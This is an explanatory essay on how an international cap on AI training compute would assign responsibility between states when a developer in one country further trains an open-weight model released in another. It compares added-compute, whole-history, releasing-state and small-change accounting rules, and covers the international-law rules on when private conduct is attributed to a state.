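# State responsibility for compute added when foreign or open-weight models are modified

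## Compute caps and models that are retrained in another country

A training-compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train an AI model. Under an international cap, states would promise one another that the developers answerable to them will keep every model below the limit, and a ledger would record the training compute charged to each state. This accounting is easy when one company trains a model in one country, but it gets harder when the company publishes the model and an unrelated developer in another country trains it further, because the model has then been trained with computation from two countries. States would need one rule for the computation added after the download and another for the computation already used to train the model. They would also have to decide how small an addition must be to be ignored.

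As of December 2026, no treaty in force appears to cap training compute. Researchers have drafted such treaties, and domestic laws address parts of the problem, but much of the subject is still debate about what states should agree to.

### Counting in FLOP

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions, and training a neural network consists almost entirely of these. Money and chip-hours are easier to grasp, but the amount of either needed for the same training run changes with the hardware. The number of operations stays the same, so a limit written in FLOP does not loosen when faster chips are released. The limit still loosens as researchers find methods that get a better model from the same number of operations, because a FLOP count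 does not reflect those gains.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training can estimate the total. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers whose trained values people call weights, and it trains on tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more operations while the training algorithm works out the correction. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

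training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count in the compute estimate. Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens. Six times 41 billion times 45 trillion is about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. This rough estimate uses the company's published figures and leaves out the later stages of training.

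An inspector with access to the data centre can instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations per second they achieved in practice. The inspector does not need to know anything about the model itself, which a developer may want to keep secret.

A ledger entry would have to name the developer, the model and the state charged, and give the FLOP used. If the model was derived from an older one, the entry would also have to name the older model and give its total FLOP.

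### What a stranger can do with open weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are published so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that these parameters contain much of what a model has learned. American laboratories generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers, where customers can use the models but cannot download them. Anyone who downloads published weights benefits from all the compute used to produce them without having to supply it. The original developer may never learn who has downloaded the weights and cannot take them back.

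Licences put some limits on how companies in other countries use a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. Its licence allows derivative models but requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Moonshot should therefore know some of its largest commercial users, but the requirement doesn't help it identify small firms or anyone who ignores the licence.

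James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that "open weight" is not the same as "open source", since a developer can release a model's weights while keeping the data and the development process private. Someone who obtains the model may therefore not know how many FLOP were used to train it, which would make it hard for their government to record that figure if a treaty expected it to.

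The base model is the published model, and a modification is any further training of it. The original developer is the organisation that trained the base model, and the modifier is a different organisation that trains it further. The releasing state is responsible for the original developer, and the modifying state is responsible for the modifier. Inherited compute is the compute used on the base model before the modification began, and added compute is the compute used for the modification alone.

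Modifications vary greatly in size. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a fairly small, chosen set of examples to teach it a style or a speciality. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling wrote and ran a job to fine-tune itself to answer without the letter "e". The job took 96 training steps, and the whole process finished in about 27 minutes. A sensible treaty would not require states to record the compute for a modification this small.

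Continued pre-training takes more compute than most other ways of modifying a model. The modifier resumes the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of general material, using new data. Moonshot made *Kimi K2.5* (2026) this way, by training its earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. A run of that length would take about 3.7×10^24 FLOP on a model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters. Moonshot modified its own model, but a foreign company with enough chips could do the same to any base model with public weights.

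In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take a large share of the compute, and it happens before any weights change, so the drafters of a cap have to decide whether it counts as training. If it doesn't, a modifier could use a lot of compute that the cap doesn't count.

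### How often it happens across borders

The clearest recent case is Tenet, a model for legal work from the San Francisco company Harvey. Moonshot AI dates its introduction to 20 August 2026. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how the company trained it from Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning, together with Fireworks, a firm that runs and trains open models. The training set held about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, each with a folder of client documents and an expert's marking scheme. Harvey trained a small add-on (a "LoRA", for low-rank adaptation) that adjusts the weights throughout the network, rather than altering K3's original weights directly. It used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months.

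A hundred and fifty chips running for sixty days make about 7.8×10^8 chip-seconds. Assuming each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, a round number well under its peak, the added compute was roughly 8×10^23 FLOP, though the real number could be several times higher or lower. With this added training, Tenet fully completed almost twice as many unseen legal tasks as unmodified K3 in Harvey's own tests.

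Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and, Krywko reported, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That left less than a month before Tenet appeared, not two, so either Harvey had the weights before the public did, or the two months include work on an earlier base model. The difference matters to anyone keeping a compute ledger, because the original developer knows who received the weights only if the handover was private.

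The same announcement covers Harvey's experiments on two other foreign base models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, both from Chinese developers, with a different training partner for each project. More companies may follow. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, described American firms beginning to look abroad for models, even as officials in Washington weigh restrictions on Chinese ones.

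Counts of models are larger and less clear. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, were based on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder. Hugging Face's analysis of 14 August 2026, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of the Qwen model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

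Neither figure sorts the modifiers by country, so an unknown share of this activity is Chinese developers working on Chinese models. Some derivatives also involve no training, so they are not modifications in the sense that matters for a cap. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the August analysis, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. It also reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for 1 percent. Most derivatives therefore probably fall far below any limit that states are likely to set. A cap near 10^25 FLOP would concern a small number of very large models.

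Two publications report the Hugging Face analysis differently. The AI Wire says that most American releases above 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models. Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, written for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, says more loosely that some American releases of that size build on Chinese models "or leverage artifacts from Chinese labs", and gives Inkling as the example.

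Inkling fits only the looser wording. Thinking Machines Lab states that it trained the model from scratch, though parts of the design follow DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Sebastian Raschka explains in his notes on Inkling's architecture that the later training began with synthetic examples from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, which is also Chinese. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. No foreign weights went into Inkling, so it has no base model and, on the definitions above, no inherited compute. Inkling is therefore the wrong example of an American modification of a Chinese model, and Tenet is a much better one.

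By American accounts, distillation also runs towards China. The Indian Express reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude model, and that experts thought such charges serious but hard to verify. That same month Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, argued that the borrowing goes both ways, since prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The two kinds of borrowing would be recorded very differently in a count of compute. An American company that trains K3 further starts from a model with a FLOP total, even if the total is secret, while a Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers doesn't have the model itself.

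### Rules for companies, promises between states

Existing law mostly regulates companies rather than states' obligations to each other. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the new version if the change is significant enough. American rules, such as California's 2025 law on frontier models, likewise bind the companies that train the models. If a company breaks these rules, a regulator can act against it, but foreign governments have no legal claim of their own.

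A treaty capping compute would bind governments to one another, and each would presumably pass laws to make its developers comply. If a developer exceeded the cap, the other parties would want to know which state had broken its obligation. The treaty could borrow useful definitions from European and American law, but neither body of law was written to determine which state is responsible.

Talks between the United States and China have not reached this point. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would open a dialogue by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its contents as an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed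 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" needs better support before it is relied on. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

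Neither government has announced a limit on training compute. A wider agreement, through the United Nations or otherwise, looks even further off, since Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### State A and State B

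Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 10^25 FLOP per model, and State A and State B have both joined it. A developer in State A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. A developer in State B downloads them and adds 2×10^24 FLOP of further training. The modified model's total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the cap, although neither developer used that much compute alone.

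The compute amounts are realistic. The finished model's total matches the estimate for Inkling, and State B's addition falls between the estimate for Tenet and the compute needed for a long round of continued pre-training. State A's developer stopped a tenth short of the limit, and State B's developer used a fifth of what the treaty allows for a single model. The finished model is a tenth over the cap, though neither developer could have made it with its own run alone. This raises the question of who is over the limit.

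## Charging the added compute or the whole history of a model

Whether State A or State B is over the limit depends on what each must enter in its ledger. Drafters can choose from four basic rules.

Under an added-compute rule, the modifying state is responsible only for the FLOP that its own developer used. If State B records 2×10^24 FLOP and State A keeps its 9×10^24, neither state exceeds the threshold, although the model's combined total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP does.

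Under a whole-history rule, the modifying state is responsible for both the compute it adds and the compute it inherits. State B therefore records 1.1×10^25 operations and exceeds the cap. State A's 9×10^24 stays on its own ledger, so the two ledgers total 2.0×10^25, although chips in the two countries performed only 1.1×10^25.

Under a releasing-state rule, any compute later used to modify a model's weights counts against the state that released them. A run in another country therefore raises State A's entry to 1.1×10^25, which is over the cap.

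A small-change rule ignores any modification below a fixed size. If the threshold is a third of the base model's compute, State B records nothing, because its developer added 2/9 of that compute, or about 22 percent.

| Rule | State A's entry | State B's entry | Sum of the ledgers | Over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 9×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | Neither |
| Whole history | 9×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 | State B |
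| Releasing state | 1.1×10^25 | 0 | 1.1×10^25 | State A |
| Small changes ignored (one third) | 9×10^24 | 0 | 9×10^24 | Neither |

Whether to charge a state for only the added compute or for the model's whole history depends on who chose the act that took the model over the cap, who could have prevented it, who gains from it, and what the cap is meant to limit.

### Added compute only

The first argument for the added-compute rule is that State B's developer chose only the run of 2×10^24 FLOP and had no say in the much larger run that State A's developer had already finished. State B also controls only the modification, since its inspectors can enter the data centre and stop it, while nobody in State B could have stopped the base run. The rule is also easy to apply, because the added compute can be calculated from chip records alone and each operation is counted exactly once.

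But charging only the added compute can leave a model over the cap with no state responsible for it. That is a serious failure if the cap exists because models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. It also invites evasion. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that has a model just under a legal threshold and wants a stronger one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the old one on general-purpose data, using an amount of compute that is below the threshold by itself but above it when added to the original training. Two companies in different countries could do the same thing without coordinating.

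One reply is to give modifications a much lower limit of their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this in an annotated draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need approval in advance. Each state promises not to carry out banned runs or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps all three thresholds.

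The draft's limits apply to each training run, defined as any process that optimises an AI's parameters with gradient-based or other learning methods. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any run after a model's pre-training. Neither the definitions nor Article IV adds the base model's compute to a later run, so the limits cap only the compute that each run adds.

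The example fits MIRI's scale if every number in it is divided by ten. State A's developer trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP, which is legal if the inspectors approve, and State B's developer adds 2×10^23. State B is in breach because its developer's run is twice the post-training limit, and establishing this doesn't require knowing how much compute went into the base model.

The commentary is less consistent than the text. A note on the definitions describes the thresholds as "the total operations used to train an AI", which would include inherited compute if a court took it literally. According to another note, MIRI intends the post-training limit for AIs that exist before the agreement takes effect. If the limit covers only those AIs, a new model could receive 9×10^23 FLOP in State A and another 9×10^23 in State B, for a total of 1.8×10^24, without either run breaking the ban. The wording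 of Article IV supports the wider reading, in which the limit also covers new models and one legal modification can bring a new model to at most 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

Repeated runs are a bigger gap because Article IV has no clause that sums them. Twenty post-training runs of 10^23 FLOP, for example, add 2×10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could still interrupt the sequence, since every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave less protection because a run counted as approved if the inspecting agency did not respond within thirty days, unless the agency asked for more time.

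Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval in either version, and for those runs the drafters rely on hardware limits. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the most anyone may operate together unmonitored, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

A low ceiling on added compute can also block a modification while allowing a new training run that uses more compute to reach the same total. A developer who downloads a model trained with 10^23 FLOP is not allowed to add 2×10^23 FLOP to it, but with the inspectors' approval the same developer may train a new model from scratch with 3×10^23 FLOP.

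### The whole history

The argument for the whole-history rule starts from the purpose of the cap. If states want to keep any model from becoming too capable, and they use compute as a proxy for capability, then they should count all the compute used to make the finished model. State B's developer took that total past 10^25. It chose the base model and the size of the run, and it could have stopped after adding 10^24. State B's government had the last opportunity to prevent the breach. The developer also benefited from the inherited compute, since it paid for less than a fifth of the total.

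The clearest counting rule of this type comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output, and reports to a regulator for models above 10^25 FLOP. His *Appendixes* define an output's "compute causal graph" as the set of all computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. A model's training compute is all the compute in its graph, including data preparation. For a fine-tuned model, this is the sum of the original model's training compute, the fine-tuning, and the preparation of the fine-tuning data.

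State A and State B's model would therefore count as at least 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is enough to require a report and is about 1 percent of Aguirre's limit. Aguirre makes the jurisdictions that host AI systems responsible for enforcing the limit, so responsibility depends on where the model runs as well as where it was trained.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also applies its limit to the finished system. The proposed treaty would forbid states to allow the development, deployment, transfer, possession or use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. If the threshold were 10^25, State B would be in breach once its developer made the modified model, and State A would also be in breach as soon as someone there downloaded a copy.

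However, the treaty text has no rule for adding up the compute of a modified model. Its threshold is based on the compute "required to develop" a system, and a lawyer for State B could argue that the modified model required only 2×10^24, since the rest was available for free. The ban on possession and use makes that reading look strained, but adding Aguirre's sentence on fine-tuning to the treaty would rule it out.

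State B can object that 82 percent of its entry comes from another country's base run, which it didn't authorise and couldn't inspect. But the entry doesn't mean State B is to blame for that run. State B answers for the total in the same way that a driver who adds the last crate to a part-loaded lorry answers for the whole lorry's weight on a weak bridge, because the bridge has to carry all of it. The driver has to be able to find out what the lorry weighs, and a whole-history rule likewise works only if original developers disclose their FLOP totals or somebody estimates them.

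The best simple measure for a modified model is the sum of the original and added compute, but it is inexact. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI for the finding that compute used on earlier models can partly replace compute in later runs. If the replacement is only partial, 9×10^24 FLOP of original training plus 2×10^24 FLOP of modification produces a weaker model than a single well-planned run of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The reverse can also happen when the modifier has better methods than the original developer had.

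The two countries also have to count compute in the same unit. Computers can store numbers in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and operations on shorter numbers are faster. MIRI's draft counts the higher of the raw number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations and give no conversion. If State A's developer trained with 9×10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers, the total under MIRI's rule would be 9×10^24. If Miotti and Wasil's treaty were applied with a conversion by bit length, the total would be a quarter of that, and State B's model would be far below the cap.

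Distillation is even harder to account for. Aguirre counts the teacher's training compute as well as the student's. On his definition, Inkling's total should include the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, which supplied some of Inkling's synthetic examples. The chain could run back indefinitely, since AI systems now produce much of the text on the internet. Aguirre ends the chain wherever a human has significantly changed the material.

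Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest adjusting for the compute that reuse saves, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. Suppose State B's developer trained a new model with 2×10^24 FLOP on the answers of State A's model. Aguirre's method gives a total of at least 1.1×10^25, and a tenfold adjustment gives 2×10^25. But in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. That adjustment gives only 5×10^24, which would make the new model legal. A treaty that counted distillation would need a much better estimate of the saving.

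### The state that published the weights

Three points favour a releasing-state rule. Publishing the weights was also a choice, and State A's developer made it before State B's developer had done anything. A government can supervise one release by one known company far more easily than thousands of downloads, some of them in states that haven't joined the treaty. State A also benefits, because its developer wins users and influence abroad.

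They support some duty on State A at release, but not charging it for the later run. State A's developer didn't decide to add the 2×10^24 FLOP, and State A's government had no power to stop it. State A is 10^24 FLOP below the cap, so if it were charged for later runs, any foreign developer that used slightly more than that on the published weights would put it in breach, and a rival could do so deliberately.

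State A could leave a margin, as a defender might suggest, but this would not reliably keep modified models within 10^25 FLOP. If modifiers typically added up to a third of the base model's compute, State A could allow publication only of models of 7.5×10^24 FLOP or less, since a third more brings those to at most 10^25. A company could, however, use ten times the base model's compute, and the only safe margin against that would be a ban on publishing large models. States might want such a ban for other reasons, but they should adopt it openly and not as the side effect of an accounting rule.

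The entry would also depend on how the ledger treats a model that several developers modify. If three foreign developers each add 2×10^24 to the same weights, they make three models of 1.1×10^25 each. A ledger that added all three contributions to the original compute would show 1.5×10^25 for State A, which is more than the compute used for any one of the models.

### Changes too small to count

Rules that exempt small changes save officials from having to record tens of thousands of jobs as small as Inkling's 27-minute demonstration. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. They also think that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities. State B's developer still chose the modification, and State B could have prevented it, but other states have little reason to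 care if the modification changes nothing that the cap is meant to limit.

The outcome of the example depends on where the threshold is set. The European Commission's one-third test is an "indicative criterion" that a new model exists, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick. State B's run, at 22 percent, falls short. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one run or several combined. Under their test, State B's run counts and puts the model over the cap.

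Their 15 percent comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula from a 2022 paper that relates training compute to a model's error on unseen text, known as its test loss. As they apply it, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1 percent from chance alone, so they look for a fall of about 2 percent before they are confident that the model has really improved. The compute needed for that is:

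0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more than before, which they round up to 15. By the same formula, State B's 22 percent would reduce the loss by about 3 percent, and adding a third would reduce it by about 4 percent. Either reduction should show up in tests.

The formula gives the point at which an improvement becomes measurable, which is not necessarily the point at which it becomes dangerous. It also assumes general training, but some specialised methods get much more improvement from a small amount of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention UL2R, which drastically improved performance on some tasks using only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute, so any threshold based on compute would miss it.

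Another weakness of percentages is that they give the most room to the largest models. A base model exactly at the 10^25 cap could grow to 1.33×10^25 under a one-third line, or to 1.15×10^25 under a 15 percent line, without an entry in any ledger. A hobbyist who adds 50 percent to a tiny model's compute crosses both lines.

A treaty could solve the hobbyist's problem with an absolute floor, for instance by ignoring every addition below 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's proposed monitoring starts. For large models, the exemption would have to shrink to about that floor as their total compute approached the cap.

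California's legislature passed a version of this with fixed thresholds, Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning counted only if the base model was already over 10^26 operations. If the example were ten times larger, State A's model would have taken 9×10^25 operations, State B's developer would add 2×10^25, and the bill would not have covered the result.

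A small-change rule also has to be paired with another rule, because it doesn't set the charge for additions above its threshold. If the whole-history rule applies there, the charge jumps. If State B's developer added 2.9×10^24 FLOP, State B would enter nothing, but if it added 3.1×10^24, State B would enter 1.21×10^25. Developers would presumably keep their additions just below the threshold.

### Counting the same compute twice

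The whole-history rule counts State A's 9×10^24 FLOP in both State A's ledger and State B's. This is harmless if the treaty limits each model, because officials compare one model's total with the cap and never need to add the ledgers together. State A's model is correctly recorded as under the cap and State B's as over it.

Charging the whole history of a model does a lot of harm if the treaty limits each state's total compute. Suppose State A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, and ten companies in State B each add 10^23 FLOP to it. Chips in the two countries have performed 1.0×10^25 FLOP in total. Under the whole-history rule, each of the ten modified models is recorded as 9.1×10^24 FLOP, and the two states' ledgers add up to 1.0×10^26, ten times the compute actually used. In general, n foreign modifications that each inherit compute I from the base model inflate the sum by n × I.

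Charging a model's whole history would change how companies behave. If State B had a yearly budget of 10^25 FLOP, a modification using 10^23 would take up 9.1×10^24 of it, because the original model's 9×10^24 would also count. Training a new model from scratch with 5×10^24 would take up only that amount, so this rule would favour the company that used fifty times as much new compute.

States could avoid double counting by recording two figures in each ledger entry. The first would be the compute that the state's own developers used, which would count towards any limit on the state's total. The second would be the compute used over the model's whole history, which officials would compare with the limit for a single model. For State B, the figures would be 2×10^24 and 1.1×10^25. The compute limits in MIRI's draft, Miotti and Wasil's treaty and Aguirre's proposal apply to runs, systems or outputs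 rather than to a state's total, so the double counting in Aguirre's method causes no problem for his proposal.

The two figures can also differ in the other direction. Aguirre's method leaves out discarded trial models. If State B's developer ran its modification five times and kept the best version, its chips would have performed 10^25 FLOP, but the model's total would still be 1.1×10^25. A budget would have to include the four discarded runs. Aguirre notes that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include less compute than his method does, so two states could follow published standards and still report different numbers for the same work.

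### Models trained before the cap begins

Many models would already exceed any cap set near the levels in these drafts. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and the number has surely risen since. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists one example, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, at about 5×10^24 FLOP.

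If the whole-history rule made no exception for older models, any modification of gpt-oss-120B, however small, would be a breach. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would go further. Its ban on possession and use contains no exception for existing systems, so everyone who had downloaded the model would have to delete it.

MIRI's draft takes a more realistic approach by counting any training of an AI that existed before the agreement as post-training. People may therefore keep using gpt-oss-120B and add up to 10^23 FLOP to it, which is 2 percent of the compute already in the model. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so using the full allowance would cost about $100,000. The percentage rules would be much looser for the same model. A 15 percent threshold would exempt additions up to 7.5×10^23 FLOP, and a one-third threshold would exempt up to 1.7×10^24 FLOP,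 which is more than MIRI's draft allows for an entirely new model.

Scher and colleagues explain that once a model's weights are public, it is feasible to prevent large modifications but not to prevent people from using the model. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. Open weights need different treatment from warships because inspectors can watch a navy break up a battleship, but nobody can confirm that every copy of a file has been destroyed.

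It is unclear whether the 10^23 allowance applies to each run or to the model's lifetime. MIRI's explanation of the thresholds permits post-training of older models "up to" the limit, which suggests a lifetime total, while Article IV limits each run. A lifetime total would be easy to check for a model that one company keeps private. For public weights, it would have to apply separately to each modified version, because developers in different countries cannot know what the others have added.

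Exempting older models also encourages developers to publish large models before the deadline. A developer that published a model trained with 10^26 FLOP the day before MIRI's agreement took effect would give every country a base model with a hundred times the training compute anyone could legally use afterwards. Drafters could weaken this incentive by exempting only models that existed on an earlier date, such as the day negotiations opened.

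Aguirre's plan avoids most of the problem. The United States would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and negotiations with other countries would follow during that pause. He also set the limit above the compute of any model that existed when he wrote, so the cap would have had no older models to exempt.

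## Which state a modification belongs to

In the example, the second developer and its chips were both in State B, so the modification clearly belonged there. Other modifications will be harder to assign, because a company may register in one country, rent chips in another and publish the model on a website run from a third. Governments sign treaties, but private companies do most of the training, so a treaty first needs a rule that makes states responsible for companies' training runs.

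### When a company's act counts as the state's

In international law, attribution rules determine when conduct counts as an act of a state. The usual statement of these rules is in the 59 Articles on state responsibility adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only taken note of them and commended them to governments, but courts still use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and similar bodies referred to the Articles or their drafts.

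A state commits a wrongful act under Article 2 if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. A compute treaty would create the obligation, and the Articles' rules of attribution would apply wherever the treaty had none of its own.

A company's conduct is not normally attributable to any state. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that a state could in theory be responsible for the conduct of everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. It explained that international law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. The developer's use of 2×10^24 FLOP is therefore not an act of State B merely because the developer is a State B company.

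The main exception is for state organs. Under Article 4, whatever a ministry, an army or a provincial government does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even if the activity is commercial. If a defence ministry fine-tunes a model on rented chips abroad, the fine-tuning is still an act of its own state.

Article 5 covers bodies that exercise governmental authority under national law without being state organs. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. By the same reasoning, a private firm that a government authorises to inspect data centres would act for the state when it approved a training run, but not when it trained its own model.

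Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice decided the leading case, Nicaragua v. United States, in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held that the contras' conduct would count as American only with proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the alleged abuses took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", though the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different question. Under either test, subsidising a developer's chips does not by itself make the model's training an act of the state.

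Government ownership of the developer is also not enough to make a modification an act of the state. The commentary in the United Nations volume treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. It cites a case in which a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its shareholding to direct the seizure. If a government did use its shares specifically to get a training run done, the run would be an act of the state. A state that gives lawful instructions generally does not take on the risk that others will carry them out unlawfully, unless it has effective control over them. This rule would apply if a ministry ordered a model below the cap and the contractor exceeded it.

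A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards, under Article 11. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was not at first an act of Iran, but it became one after Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The Commission requires more than praise, because governments often endorse things without accepting responsibility for them. A minister who congratulates a company on a model over the cap has not adopted the run, but a government that takes over an unfinished run and completes it probably has.

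### Promising not to permit it

Few commercial modifications fall under these exceptions. Treaties usually deal with private conduct by having each state promise to prevent it and answer for its own failure to do so. In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed the chairman and several members of a commission that was marking the border with Albania. Jurists appointed through the League of Nations advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminals. Similarly, in the embassy case, Iran was already in breach before it adopted the seizure, because it had not done enough to protect the embassy.

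Scher and colleagues use this method in MIRI's draft. In Article IV, each state's promise not to conduct runs above the limits covers its ministries and armies, and its promise "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them covers companies. As precedents for the domestic laws that would bind those companies, they cite the 1998 act that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms and the changes to the US Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

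How hard a state has to try depends on how its duty is worded. International lawyers usually read a duty to prevent something as a duty of best efforts, so a state must take all reasonable or necessary measures but does not have to guarantee that the event won't happen. For compute, reasonable measures would presumably include a law against runs over the cap, a register of large chip clusters, inspections and the power to switch a cluster off.

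A state could do all of this and still miss a run. State B's developer could add its 2×10^24 FLOP in sixty days with about 390 chips, if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A careful government could therefore overlook 390 chips without breaching a best-efforts duty.

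Drafters who find that too lenient could write a guarantee instead, because the Commission's rules on attribution yield where a state has given a specific undertaking. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, makes each state responsible for its national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. A guarantee would give governments a stronger reason to search for hidden runs, and other states would not have to prove that a government had been careless. But a government could do everything right and still be in breach, which would make some states less willing to sign.

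The date of the breach matters too, because other states cannot object to a breach that has not happened yet. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty of prevention when the event it had to prevent occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event does. If the treaty counts all the compute used over a model's history, State B's developer can add 10^24 FLOP before reaching the limit. It reaches the limit halfway through the run, so if State B was negligent, it is in breach from day 30 to day 60. Lax inspection before day 30 does not breach this duty. The model still exists after day 60, but the Commission does not treat an act as continuing merely because its effects last. The breach would continue only if the treaty banned possession of the model as well as the run.

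A duty to report gives other states grounds to complain earlier. MIRI's draft requires each state to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, whether the state or an entity within its jurisdiction conducts it. State B would breach this duty on the first day of an undeclared run, a month before the model crossed the cap.

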